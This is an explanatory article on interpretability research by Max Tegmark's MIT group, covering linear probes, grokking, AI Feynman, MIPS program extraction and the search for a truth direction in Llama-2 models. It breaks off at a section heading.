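# Physics-inspired interpretability and deep learning science from Max Tegmark's group at MIT

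## The research group and the terms needed to follow its work

Max Tegmark's small research group in the physics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studies how artificial neural networks work inside. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Its builders can read every weight and still not know how the network arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the group's main field, is the attempt to work that out from the weights.

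According to MIT's profile *Max Tegmark*, he spent his first 25 years as a physicist mainly on cosmology and quantum information, came to MIT in September 2004, and now works chiefly on "the physics of intelligence", using techniques from physics to understand both brains and AI systems. His group has ties to the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), which the US National Science Foundation funds and which has brought together researchers from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University and Tufts since 2020. Tegmark's group uses physics to help people understand AI. James Halverson, a Northeastern physicist who has written with Tegmark, told Northeastern Global News (2026) that this is the "less expected" part of IAIFI, whose basic premise is that AI can improve physics.

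The group later took the name Tegmark AI Safety Group. On its web page, it lists three aims in rising order of ambition: to diagnose whether an AI system is trustworthy, to make it more trustworthy, and to guarantee that it is. Guaranteeing this would mean extracting the knowledge and algorithms a network has learned and rebuilding them in a form that people can formally verify. Tegmark wrote in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit he founded and chairs, that he would trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he could prove it.

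This line of work began in 2022, when Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, traced a delayed kind of learning to the order that forms among a network's internal vectors. In October of that year, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, tied the delay to the overall size of the weights. In 2023, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* offered an explanation of why larger models improve so regularly, and the group introduced brain-inspired modular training, a method that favours short connections between neurons. That year, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also looked inside language models for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for maps and timelines. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed a new kind of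 network that they found more accurate and easier to read on small scientific problems. Members of the group also studied circular representations of weekdays and months, and tested sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal vectors into simpler parts.

"The group" is a loose term for the people who did this work. Its web page lists only Tegmark and five students: Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud, David Baek, Josh Engels and Subhash Kantamneni. Samuel Marks was at Northeastern University when he wrote the truth paper with Tegmark. Wes Gurnee was at MIT, but his support came from Dimitris Bertsimas, an operations researcher there, and from an Open Philanthropy grant. Mike Williams, who works on dark-sector physics and directs IAIFI, co-wrote *Towards Understanding Grokking*. The KAN paper has eight authors, from MIT, Caltech and Northeastern. Tegmark is the only co-author common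 to all these papers.

### One sentence inside a transformer

Marks and Tegmark built one of their datasets from sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]," such as "The city of Paris is in France." A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Most of today's language models are transformers, which process the Paris sentence as follows.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here the tokens are roughly *The*, *city*, *of*, *Paris*, *is*, *in*, *France* and the full stop. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. In Meta's Llama-2 models, which both papers used, the length ranges from 4,096 in the smallest to 8,192 in the largest. Geometrically, the vector is a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with that many dimensions. At this stage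 the vector for *Paris* is the same in every text, whether the word means the French city or the Trojan prince.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard network of weighted sums followed by a fixed nonlinear function, which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an adjustment and adds it, so that for any one token

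vector after layer *k* = vector after layer *k* − 1 + what layer *k* computes.

This running total is the residual stream, and later layers read from it what earlier layers have added. Here, an activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token, such as the residual-stream vector at *Paris* after layer 20. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the most recent token into a probability for every possible next token. Given the text "The city of Paris is in", it should assign *France* a high probability.

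In models of this type, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The activation at *Paris* cannot contain information about the word *France*, which comes later, but the activation at the full stop can contain information about the whole statement. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for a place's location in the activation at the last token of its name, and Marks and Tegmark looked for a statement's truth or falsehood in the activation at the full stop.

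The usual tool for reading an activation is a linear probe. The researcher runs many statements through the model, some true and some false ("The city of Paris is in Japan."), saves the activation **h** at the full stop each time, and fits a vector **w** and a constant *b* so that the score

**w** · **h** + *b*

comes out positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. The score is just a weighted sum of the numbers in **h**. Geometrically it measures how far **h** lies along the direction of **w**. The simplest recipe for **w** is to take the average activation of the true statements and subtract the average activation of the false ones. If the score also sorts statements that played no part in the fitting, there is a case for calling the property a linear representation: it varies along a fixed direction in activation space, and a projection onto that direction reads it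 out. The case is only as broad as the test statements, however. A probe that works on cities may be picking up something that merely goes along with truth in sentences about cities.

For a quantity such as latitude the probe is a regression. Gurnee and Tegmark stacked the activations of many place names into a matrix *A*, put the real coordinates into a matrix *Y*, and chose the coefficients *W* that minimise

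‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large coefficients, because a probe with thousands of them can otherwise memorise much of its training set. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength, λ, on the training data and scored the probes by R² on places held back from the fitting. R² is the share of the variance in the real coordinates that the predictions explain; 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

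A good score shows that the information can be read out, but not that the model uses it, as Gurnee and Tegmark themselves caution. To test whether the model uses it, researchers perform a causal intervention, which means changing an activation partway through a computation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

In one experiment, Marks and Tegmark used a short prompt containing two statements labeled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They made a second version with Toronto in place of Chicago, which changed the correct label from FALSE to TRUE. They ran the Toronto version and saved its activations. Then they ran the Chicago version, swapped in the saved activation at one token and one layer, let the rest of the computation continue, and recorded the log-probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. The larger this difference, the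 more the answer depends on that activation. Repeating the swap for each token and layer showed them where in the network to look. One can also add a multiple of the probe's direction **w** to the activation. If the model relies on that direction for truth, this should make it treat a false statement as true.

### Training, loss and the size of the weights

Activations change with every sentence, but weights change only during training. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly measures the network's error, called the loss, on a batch of examples, then nudges each weight in the direction that reduces it. For a language model, the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the next token is *France*, a model that gave it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 using natural logarithms, and one that gave it 0.9 has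 a loss of about 0.11.

Training loss is the loss on the examples used to adjust the weights, and test loss is the loss on examples the researchers set aside. A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, including any errors in them, without finding a pattern that carries over to new ones. Its training loss is then close to zero while its test loss stays high, which is called overfitting. A network generalizes if it also does well on the test examples. Training accuracy and test accuracy are the shares of right answers on the same two sets of examples.

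Two further terms matter for the group's theories of training. The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with only two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training, usually by multiplying each one by a factor slightly below 1 at every step, in addition to the update that reduces the loss. With a factor of 0.999, a weight that receives no other updates halves in about 700 steps. Weight decay makes solutions that need large weights harder to maintain, so training tends to drift towards solutions that work with smaller ones.

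Researchers also compare whole training runs with each other. A scaling law is the regular fall of a model's loss as its parameters (another word for its weights), its training data or its computing budget grow. The KAN paper writes it as

loss ∝ *N*^(−α),

where *N* is the number of parameters and α the scaling exponent. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α. The exponent makes a large practical difference. At α = 1 a model with twice as many parameters has half the loss, while at α = 0.1 the same doubling takes off only about 7 per cent.

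### Modular addition and grokking

Much of the group's work on training uses modular addition, a task far smaller than language. The numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. To add modulo 12, one adds the numbers, divides by 12 and keeps the remainder. A researcher can train a network on some of the 12 × 12 = 144 possible sums and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 9 comes after 8 or that either is a quantity, so anything it learns about them must come from the sums. Memorising the training sums does not help with the others, so the test clearly distinguishes memorisation from generalization. The task is also small enough to analyse in full.

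Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of experiment in *Grokking*, after Power and colleagues presented an earlier version at a 2021 workshop. The team, most of them at OpenAI, trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on tables of this sort, mostly modulo 97, where addition alone gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 sums. Their best-known result comes from modular division, in which *x*/*y* is the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*. Modulo 7, for instance, 3/5 = 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3. Division is closely related to addition, because apart from the case *x* = 0, the division table modulo 97 is the subtraction table modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. For the network, these two tables are the same task.

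Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table and plotted its accuracy on both the training equations and the ones they had held back. Training accuracy came close to 100 per cent in fewer than 1,000 steps. By ordinary standards the run was then over and had failed, because the network had memorised its half of the table and did little better on the other half than blind guessing, which gets about one answer in 97 right. Accuracy on the held-back equations hardly moved until about 100,000 steps, then climbed until it was nearly perfect at close to a million. Grokking is generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training data.

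The loss on the held-back equations rose from about 100 steps until about 100,000, then began to fall. By this measure, the network was getting worse at those equations for most of the wait.

That run had no weight decay, so grokking can happen without it. The authors chose this setting to show how late generalization can begin. In most of their other experiments, they used the factor of 0.999 per step. They compared methods on one task, composing permutations of five objects, and weight decay had by far the largest effect. With it, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the other methods.

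The length of the delay also depends heavily on how much of the table is in the training set. On the permutation task, when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing another one per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger training sets the two curves stayed much closer together, and long delays were typical only near the smallest amount of data from which the network could generalize.

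## The case for simple structure and the case against

Tegmark's group expects that much of what a network learns can be described briefly, using a few variables or a simple shape, even when the network has millions of weights. This expectation predates the group's work on language models and began as an argument about the world the training data comes from.

### Why a small network can be enough

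In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) try to explain why networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can classify images well. If each pixel can take 256 shades of grey, there are 256 to the power of one million possible one-megapixel images. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each image, which is far more probabilities than the universe has atoms (about 10⁷⁸). They argue that networks can handle only a minute fraction of all conceivable functions, and that the laws of physics produce data from nearly the same fraction.

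To make this precise they turn the question round. Instead of the probability that a given image shows a cat, they consider the probability that a cat would give rise to that image. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other. Physicists would call the negative logarithm of this second probability a Hamiltonian, or energy, and the Hamiltonians of physics tend to be polynomials of degree 2 to 4. A network can compute these cheaply, because a polynomial needs only addition, which networks do anyway, and multiplication, which takes four neurons. If σ is the smooth nonlinear function that each neuron applies, then for small *u* and *v*

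[σ(*u* + *v*) + σ(−*u* − *v*) − σ(*u* − *v*) − σ(−*u* + *v*)] / 4σ″(0) ≈ *uv*.

The constant and linear terms cancel, and the quadratic terms leave the product.

Low degree alone still leaves many coefficients. Locality, which means that things directly affect only what is next to them, removes most of these. Symmetry, which means that the rule stays the same under some change, such as a shift in time, removes more. Lin and colleagues illustrate both with a microphone that records air pressure at *n* successive moments. A general quadratic Hamiltonian for the recording has (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 parameters, which is 501,501 for 1,000 moments. If each reading interacts directly only with its neighbours, they count 2*n* parameters, or 2,000. If the rule is also the same at every moment, three parameters remain.

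Compositionality means that complicated things come about through a chain of simpler steps. In Lin and colleagues' example from cosmology, about ten parameters determine how matter clumped in the early universe, the clumping determines the pattern of the microwave background, and radio noise from our galaxy and the telescope then turns the pattern into a data set of about 10¹² numbers. Recovering the ten parameters requires undoing these steps. Lin and colleagues prove that the steps can be undone one at a time without losing any information about the parameters that remains in the data, so a network with many layers can use a few layers for each step. Doing all the work in a single hidden layer can require far more neurons. A deep network that multiplies *n* numbers pair by pair needs about 4*n* neurons, while a network with one hidden layer needs 2ⁿ. For 32 numbers, that is 128 neurons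 (the paper gives 160) compared with about 4.3 billion.

This shows that small networks exist for data of a certain kind, but the authors set aside whether training finds them. They also warn that a simple law can be hard to see. If some variables of a simple physical system are discarded, or only scrambled functions of them are observed, the remaining data is generally messy, and it may be impossible to tell from a trained network's weights that the underlying law was simple. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) takes up the question of training. It argues that the interesting problem is how networks find the functions that recognise a dog from pixels, and that a class of low-degree polynomials does not answer it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis written from a physicist's point of view, keeps locality and compositionality as its two key principles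 but studies how networks find and exploit them.

The case for simple structure is harder to make for text than for data from microphones or galaxies. Lin and colleagues concede that drawings, writing and music are probably more complex than simple physical systems, but expect them to be far closer to natural data than to random noise. That is plausible, but almost anything is closer to natural data than random noise is, and the comparison does not show how short a description of a language model could be.

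### Recovering a formula from a table of numbers

One way to apply the idea is to generate a table of numbers from a physical law and test whether the law's simplicity helps to recover it. Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits such a table. Kepler did it by hand for the orbit of Mars, which took him four years and about 40 failed attempts. Having a computer try every formula in order of length soon becomes impractical, because the number of candidates grows exponentially. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) narrows the search by looking for the properties that Lin and colleagues had described.

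Their example is Newton's law of gravitation:

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂ / [(*x*₂ − *x*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *y*₁)² + (*z*₂ − *z*₁)²].

The program receives the values of the nine inputs and of *F*, with their units, but no formula. It begins with dimensional analysis. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so the program can combine the inputs into ratios without units, such as *a* = *m*₂/*m*₁ and *b* = *x*₂/*x*₁, which leaves six variables. It then tries polynomials up to degree four, and after that it searches by brute force through strings of symbols, starting with the shortest.

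If neither works, the program trains a neural network on the table. The network's only job is to estimate the function at points that the table lacks, so that the program can run tests on it. One test adds the same amount to two inputs. If the output does not change, only their difference matters, and the program replaces the pair with that difference. For gravity this happens twice, which leaves four variables: *a*, *b* and two differences, *g* and *h*. Another test looks for separability, by holding inputs at fixed values *c*₁ and *c*₂ and checking whether

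*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *f*(*x*₁, *c*₂) *f*(*c*₁, *x*₂) / *f*(*c*₁, *c*₂).

This holds if *f* is a function of *x*₁ times a function of *x*₂. In the gravity problem, *a* splits off from the rest, leaving two easy puzzles, *a* itself and 1/[(*b* − 1)² + *g*² + *h*²]. The program inverts the second to get a quadratic polynomial. It runs the whole procedure again on every simplified puzzle.

Udrescu and Tegmark's program, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 equations they took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Eureqa, the best competing program they found, recovered 71 (their conclusion gives 68 per cent). But they had tuned AI Feynman on these same equations, so a fairer test is the set of 20 harder equations they picked from other textbooks after fixing the settings. AI Feynman solved 18 of those and Eureqa solved 3. The brute-force search would have needed about two years to find one of the two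 equations AI Feynman missed, and about 100 times the age of the universe to find the other.

Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on a further set of formulas, most of them arbitrary combinations of elementary functions that are unlikely to occur in nature. Its score fell to 66.7 per cent, against 48.9 for Eureqa, and they attribute the drop to the formulas' lack of symmetry and separability. The method therefore works best when the hidden law has the structure that Lin and colleagues expect of the world. But physics textbooks are a favourable sample, because they collect the laws that people managed to write down. Udrescu and Tegmark also left out equations with derivatives or integrals and generated all the data themselves.

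The method was also sensitive to noise. It could still recover most equations when the data contained errors of one part in 10,000, but fewer than half when the errors reached one per cent. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, made the method far more robust and had it look for the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applies the method to the Moon's uneven motion and finds that automated symbolic regression still relies on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates, and has trouble distinguishing physical effects from noise.

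### How simplified models earn trust in physics

Physicists routinely trust models that leave out most of a system's details. The Ising model treats a magnet as a grid of arrows that can only point up or down, with a lower energy when neighbouring arrows point the same way. Real magnets are more complicated, but in three dimensions the model correctly predicts the exponent that describes how magnetism fades as certain magnets approach their critical temperature. The same exponent describes how the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour fades near the fluid's critical point, even though a fluid has no arrows. Success in such a different system is good evidence that the missing details do not affect the exponent.

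Physicists can also calculate why details drop out. Lin and colleagues do this for a toy family of images whose Hamiltonian is a sum of terms with coefficients *y*₀, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, where the later terms depend on finer variations in brightness. If one averages the image over blocks of *b* × *b* pixels and rescales, each coefficient changes to

*y*ᵢ′ = *b*^(2−2*i*) *y*ᵢ.

With *b* = 10, *y*₀ grows a hundredfold, *y*₁ stays the same, *y*₂ shrinks to a hundredth and *y*₃ to a ten-thousandth. After a few rounds, only the first two matter. A description that keeps only the variables that still matter is called an effective theory. For example, predicting whether Alice will burn her finger in a liquid requires the liquid's temperature but not the positions of its roughly 10²³ particles. Lin and colleagues add that an effective theory makes sense only once someone has specified what it should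 predict. Temperature wouldn't help locate a particular molecule.

A phase diagram shows the conditions under which each kind of behaviour occurs. The diagram for water has temperature on one axis and pressure on the other, with lines separating ice, liquid and vapour. People trust it because they can pick a point that nobody has measured, read off the phase and check it. For a neural network, the axes might be two training settings, such as the strength of weight decay and the size of each training step, and the regions might be memorisation and generalisation. Drawing such a diagram for one small network is fairly easy. Predicting where the boundaries will lie for a network or task that wasn't used to draw them is harder, but it would justify the comparison with water.

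### From a trained network to a program

The group also has a practical reason to hope for simplicity. If what a network has learned has no compact form, it may be too long to rebuild and prove things about. The Tegmark AI Safety Group's web page lists three aims, which are to diagnose, improve and guarantee the trustworthiness of AI systems. Diagnosis might need only a partial understanding of a system. To improve or guarantee trustworthiness, the group works on ways to automatically extract what a network has learned. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark says black-box networks should be replaced with "intelligible intelligence", which he considers the best chance of beneficial artificial general intelligence.

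Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried the whole route on a small scale. Their system, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), turns recurrent neural networks into Python code. A recurrent network reads a list one element at a time and keeps a running vector, the hidden state **h**, which it updates at each step:

**h**ᵢ = *f*(**h**ᵢ₋₁, **x**ᵢ), **y**ᵢ = *g*(**h**ᵢ).

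Here **x** is the input and **y** the output. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly on test examples. The weights of this network usually look random, even though it is tiny, partly because the coordinates of the hidden state are arbitrary. One can stretch or rotate the hidden state in endless ways and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any output. MIPS uses this freedom to put the weights into a simple standard form.

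MIPS then tries to decode all the hidden states that occur as bits or whole numbers. For example, if one-dimensional states sit at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the points are 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2 and the network is presumably storing the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. Decoding the states turns *f* and *g* into lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce them, in some cases with the brute-force solver from AI Feynman. A template turns the formulas into a program.

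For binary addition, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which represent two bits: the current output digit and the carry. MIPS produced the addition method children learn at school. Of the two input bits and the old carry, the new digit is 1 if an odd number are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the code correctly adds binary numbers of any length. They did the proof by hand, but it is a small, complete example of the group's third aim.

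On a benchmark of 62 tasks with lists of bits or integers, MIPS solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when the researchers asked it to write code from examples. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The researchers had discarded every task that their networks failed to learn, so in the 30 tasks MIPS did not solve, it failed to extract a program from a network that already worked. In some cases, noise put a few wrong integers into the lookup table. In others, such as finding the most common digit so far, the network stored information in continuous variables that MIPS cannot decode. Michaud and colleagues had not yet extended the method to transformers or to much larger networks, and the largest hidden state in the benchmark had 81 dimensions.

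### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can score perfectly on information that a network never uses. For example, suppose a network copies two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, into its hidden layer and then outputs *x*₁. A probe on the hidden layer recovers *x*₂ with an R² of 1, even though changing *x*₂ never changes the output. A probe can also succeed when the network has learned nothing. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a random invertible matrix, every weighted sum of the inputs is also a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, so a linear probe can recover from the outputs anything it could recover from the inputs.

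A further worry with language models is that the property may already be present in the statistics of the text. Towns in one region appear in the same articles, next to the same rivers and surnames. A static word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from which words occur together, will tend to place such towns near each other without processing any context. It is therefore the obvious control for a claim that a language model has built a map.

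A defender of simple structure can reply that information must be present before a model can use it, so a probe is a sensible place to begin. To show that the model does use it, they need to intervene by pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction, which should change the relevant answers without changing unrelated ones. A push of equal size in a random direction should do much less, since any large enough disturbance can upset a network. The sceptic is right if the push has no more effect than a random one, or if static embeddings give an equally good map. MIPS passes a test of this kind on the tasks it solves, because its programs compute every output from the decoded bits and integers alone.

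### Many overlapping heuristics

Modular addition has one exact rule that covers every case, and a researcher can keep training until the network gets every sum right. Neither is true of most language. To complete "The city of Paris is in", a model could draw on a memorised phrase, on the many French things that occur near the word *Paris*, and on the habit of English sentences of this form to end in the name of a country. Each of these helps often enough to lower the loss, and a transformer adds their contributions together in the residual stream. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to replace a dozen useful shortcuts with one rule. The argument of Lin and colleagues does not exclude this, since proving that a small network could do the job does not show how a large one uses its extra capacity.

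If models do rely on collections of shortcuts, they are also hard to study. When an experimenter disables one shortcut, the others may compensate, making it look as if the disabled one did nothing. A smooth curve fitted to the activations may be the average of several crude rules. For example, one explanation of how models do arithmetic is based on heuristics, while a competing one is based on an elegant circular structure.

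The results for MIPS give this objection some indirect support. MIPS extracted a correct program for running addition modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8, although the networks performed all of these tasks perfectly. Heuristics may explain the failures, but noise or continuous variables could equally be the cause. The results do show that a tool built to find rules can fail on a network that performs a task perfectly, even when the task has a one-line rule. MIPS also had the advantage of working on the smallest network that could do each task, whereas companies build language models to be large.

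A physicist would answer that a gas is also messy in detail, yet temperature still describes it usefully. This argument is convincing only if a rule found in a small model predicts what a large one will do on inputs chosen beforehand, including which mistakes it will make. The sceptics are right if the rule covers only a modest share of cases and the rest need a long list of exceptions.

### Simple baselines

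An account of a network can be true and elegant without being useful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, including Tegmark, gives the field both scientific and engineering goals and says that many of the benefits will have to wait for better methods. For an engineering goal, such as detecting a model's false statements, the fair comparison is with the simplest method that does the same job. This might be a linear probe, a well-written prompt or a second model that reads the first one's answers. An elaborate decomposition of the activations has to do better than these on new examples with similar resources. Researchers later applied this test to sparse autoencoders.

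The comparison also needs a fair baseline. In the MIPS comparison, GPT-4 Turbo received a pair of ten-element lists and three attempts at each task, while the recurrent networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples, or about 41 million examples. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can never show that MIPS is better than a language model, only that it can solve some tasks that a language model misses. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, so current models may be able to solve the 13 tasks that only MIPS solved.

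How much this objection matters depends on the goal of the research. A physicist may value a confirmed prediction about how networks learn even if it never leads to a tool. A company that wants to monitor its models has no reason to prefer a more elegant lie detector if a plainer one catches more lies. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the group's third aim, because neither a probe nor a prompt can prove that a network will behave as intended. A proof about a network in real use would be valuable even if it were slow and expensive to obtain. However, the proof in *Opening the AI black box* covers only an adder whose rule fits in two lines of code.

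## Is there a single direction for truth in a language model?

A linear probe for truth would make a lie detector that needs little compute, but only if it worked on statements of every kind. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark looked for such a probe in the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter Llama-2 models. If one direction separated true from false statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, it would be hard to explain as a cue from any one topic.

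### The statements

Marks and Tegmark wrote most of their statements from templates and kept to facts that the models can very likely get right. For each large city, they wrote one true and one false statement about which country it is in. They chose the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so a sentence that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. A second dataset contains translations, such as the false statement "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (it means "chair"). Other datasets compare two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, written as words. They also negated the city and Spanish statements with "not", joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or", and borrowed three rougher datasets from earlier work.

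The main worry was that a probe might measure how probable a statement is as text. The log-probability that the 70B model gives a statement correlates with the statement's truth at 0.85 for the cities and 0.95 for the Spanish words. For the negated datasets, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89, so a probe that measured only probability would fail on them. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model ranks *France* above every other country, which makes the sentence false. As a further check, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 passages of non-factual text from an older model, LLaMA-13B, for a dataset called *likely*. Each passage ends in the token that LLaMA-13B rated either most probable or 100th most probable.

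### Finding the activations and comparing datasets

When Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between the Chicago and Toronto prompts, the 13B model's answer changed noticeably for swaps in three places: the city's name, the statement's last word and the full stop after it, and the end of the prompt, where the model's answer can already be read off. They guessed that the activations at that word and full stop hold the statement's truth value. The 70B model showed the same pattern for the cities but not for the Spanish words.

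They then plotted the full-stop activations using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next most variable direction, and so on. Although this method does not use the labels, the true and false statements in each template dataset separated in the plane of the first two components in the 13B and 70B models. The templates made this easier because the statements in one dataset differ in little besides their truth.

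The directions separating true from false statements often agreed across datasets, but not always. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the token *eighty*. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, but in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. The 13B model's directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association between words. This would then correlate with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in statements like "Beijing is not in China".

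A stricter test is to train a probe on one dataset and apply it to another. In the two larger models, probes trained only on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish translations. Probes trained on *likely* did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of this the wording alone could explain. Garg trained classifiers on short strings of letters and words from the statements, without using a language model. Within the number datasets, these classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's success there is very little evidence of a truth direction. When Garg trained a classifier on the numbers and tested it on the Spanish words, its accuracy fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. Transfer between datasets is therefore much better evidence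 than high accuracy within one.

### Two ways to choose the direction

Researchers usually fit a linear probe by logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark argue that this can give a good classifier that points in the wrong direction. A sketch with two coordinates shows how. Let truth, *t*, be +1 or −1 and lie along (1, 0). Let another feature, *s*, take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 regardless of truth, and lie along (1, 1). The activation is then

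**h** = *t*(1, 0) + *s*(1, 1) = (*t* + *s*, *s*).

Over many statements *s* averages to zero, so the true statements have mean **μ**⁺ = (1, 0) and the false ones **μ**⁻ = (−1, 0). Their difference is

**θ** = **μ**⁺ − **μ**⁻ = (2, 0),

which points exactly along truth. This is the mass-mean probe. As a classifier it does poorly here, because its score is proportional to *t* + *s*, and a true statement with *s* = −2 gets a negative score.

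When a straight line can separate the classes, logistic regression converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. In the sketch this direction is (1, −1), since **h** · (1, −1) = *t* for any value of *s*. Logistic regression then classifies every statement correctly, but its direction is 45 degrees away from the truth direction.

The difference matters when researchers add the direction to an activation. Adding (2, 0) changes *t* from −1 to +1 and does not change *s*. Adding (1, −1), which is 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), makes the same change to *t* but also lowers *s* by 1. If a later layer computes truth by projecting onto (1, 0), adding (1, −1) produces only half the intended change.

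Marks and Tegmark correct the mass-mean score to **θ**ᵀΣ⁻¹**h** for classifying new statements of the same kind as the training set, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary within each class. With a little noise added to the sketch, the correction turns (2, 0) almost into the direction of (1, −1). They prove that the corrected probe and logistic regression agree when the data are normally distributed with equal covariance in both classes. Mass-mean probing thus uses Σ⁻¹**θ** to classify statements and **θ** as the best guess at the feature's direction.

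### Pushing a statement from false to true

To find out whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark gave them two labeled Spanish translations and a third to label. They added **θ** to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one, and recorded *D*, the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. For false statements the normalized effect is

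(*D* after the push − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements).

A value of 0 means the push does nothing, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. None of the probes were trained on Spanish words.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
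| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| *Likely* text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| *Likely* text | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction from cities and negations had almost the full effect (.85 and .97), while logistic regression reached only .33 and .52. The two kinds of probe had classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. In the 70B model the difference is much smaller, and logistic regression does slightly better at changing true to false. The comparison also doesn't include a random direction of equal length as a control.

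The *likely* rows raise doubts about whether these directions represent truth. In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction from merely likely text had effects of .70 and .54, more than logistic regression achieved with truth labels. Marks and Tegmark point to the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the Spanish dataset, but say they cannot explain why a direction that classifies truth so badly works so well. With a correlation that high, the test cannot distinguish a push towards *true* from a push towards *probable*. Repeating the test on the negated translations would help, because there the two pushes should have opposite effects.

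*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) later used *Likely* to train mass-mean probes in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, comparing ordinary activations with vectors derived from the MLP. Probes on the derived vectors transferred better to factual datasets, which the paper presents as a sign that these vectors capture the act of producing a truthful statement. But the probes learned plausibility, so they may have transferred better only because plausible statements in those datasets tend to be true.

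Marks and Tegmark also concede that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Their template statements are all uncontroversial, so educated people believe all the true ones.

### Why "not" causes trouble

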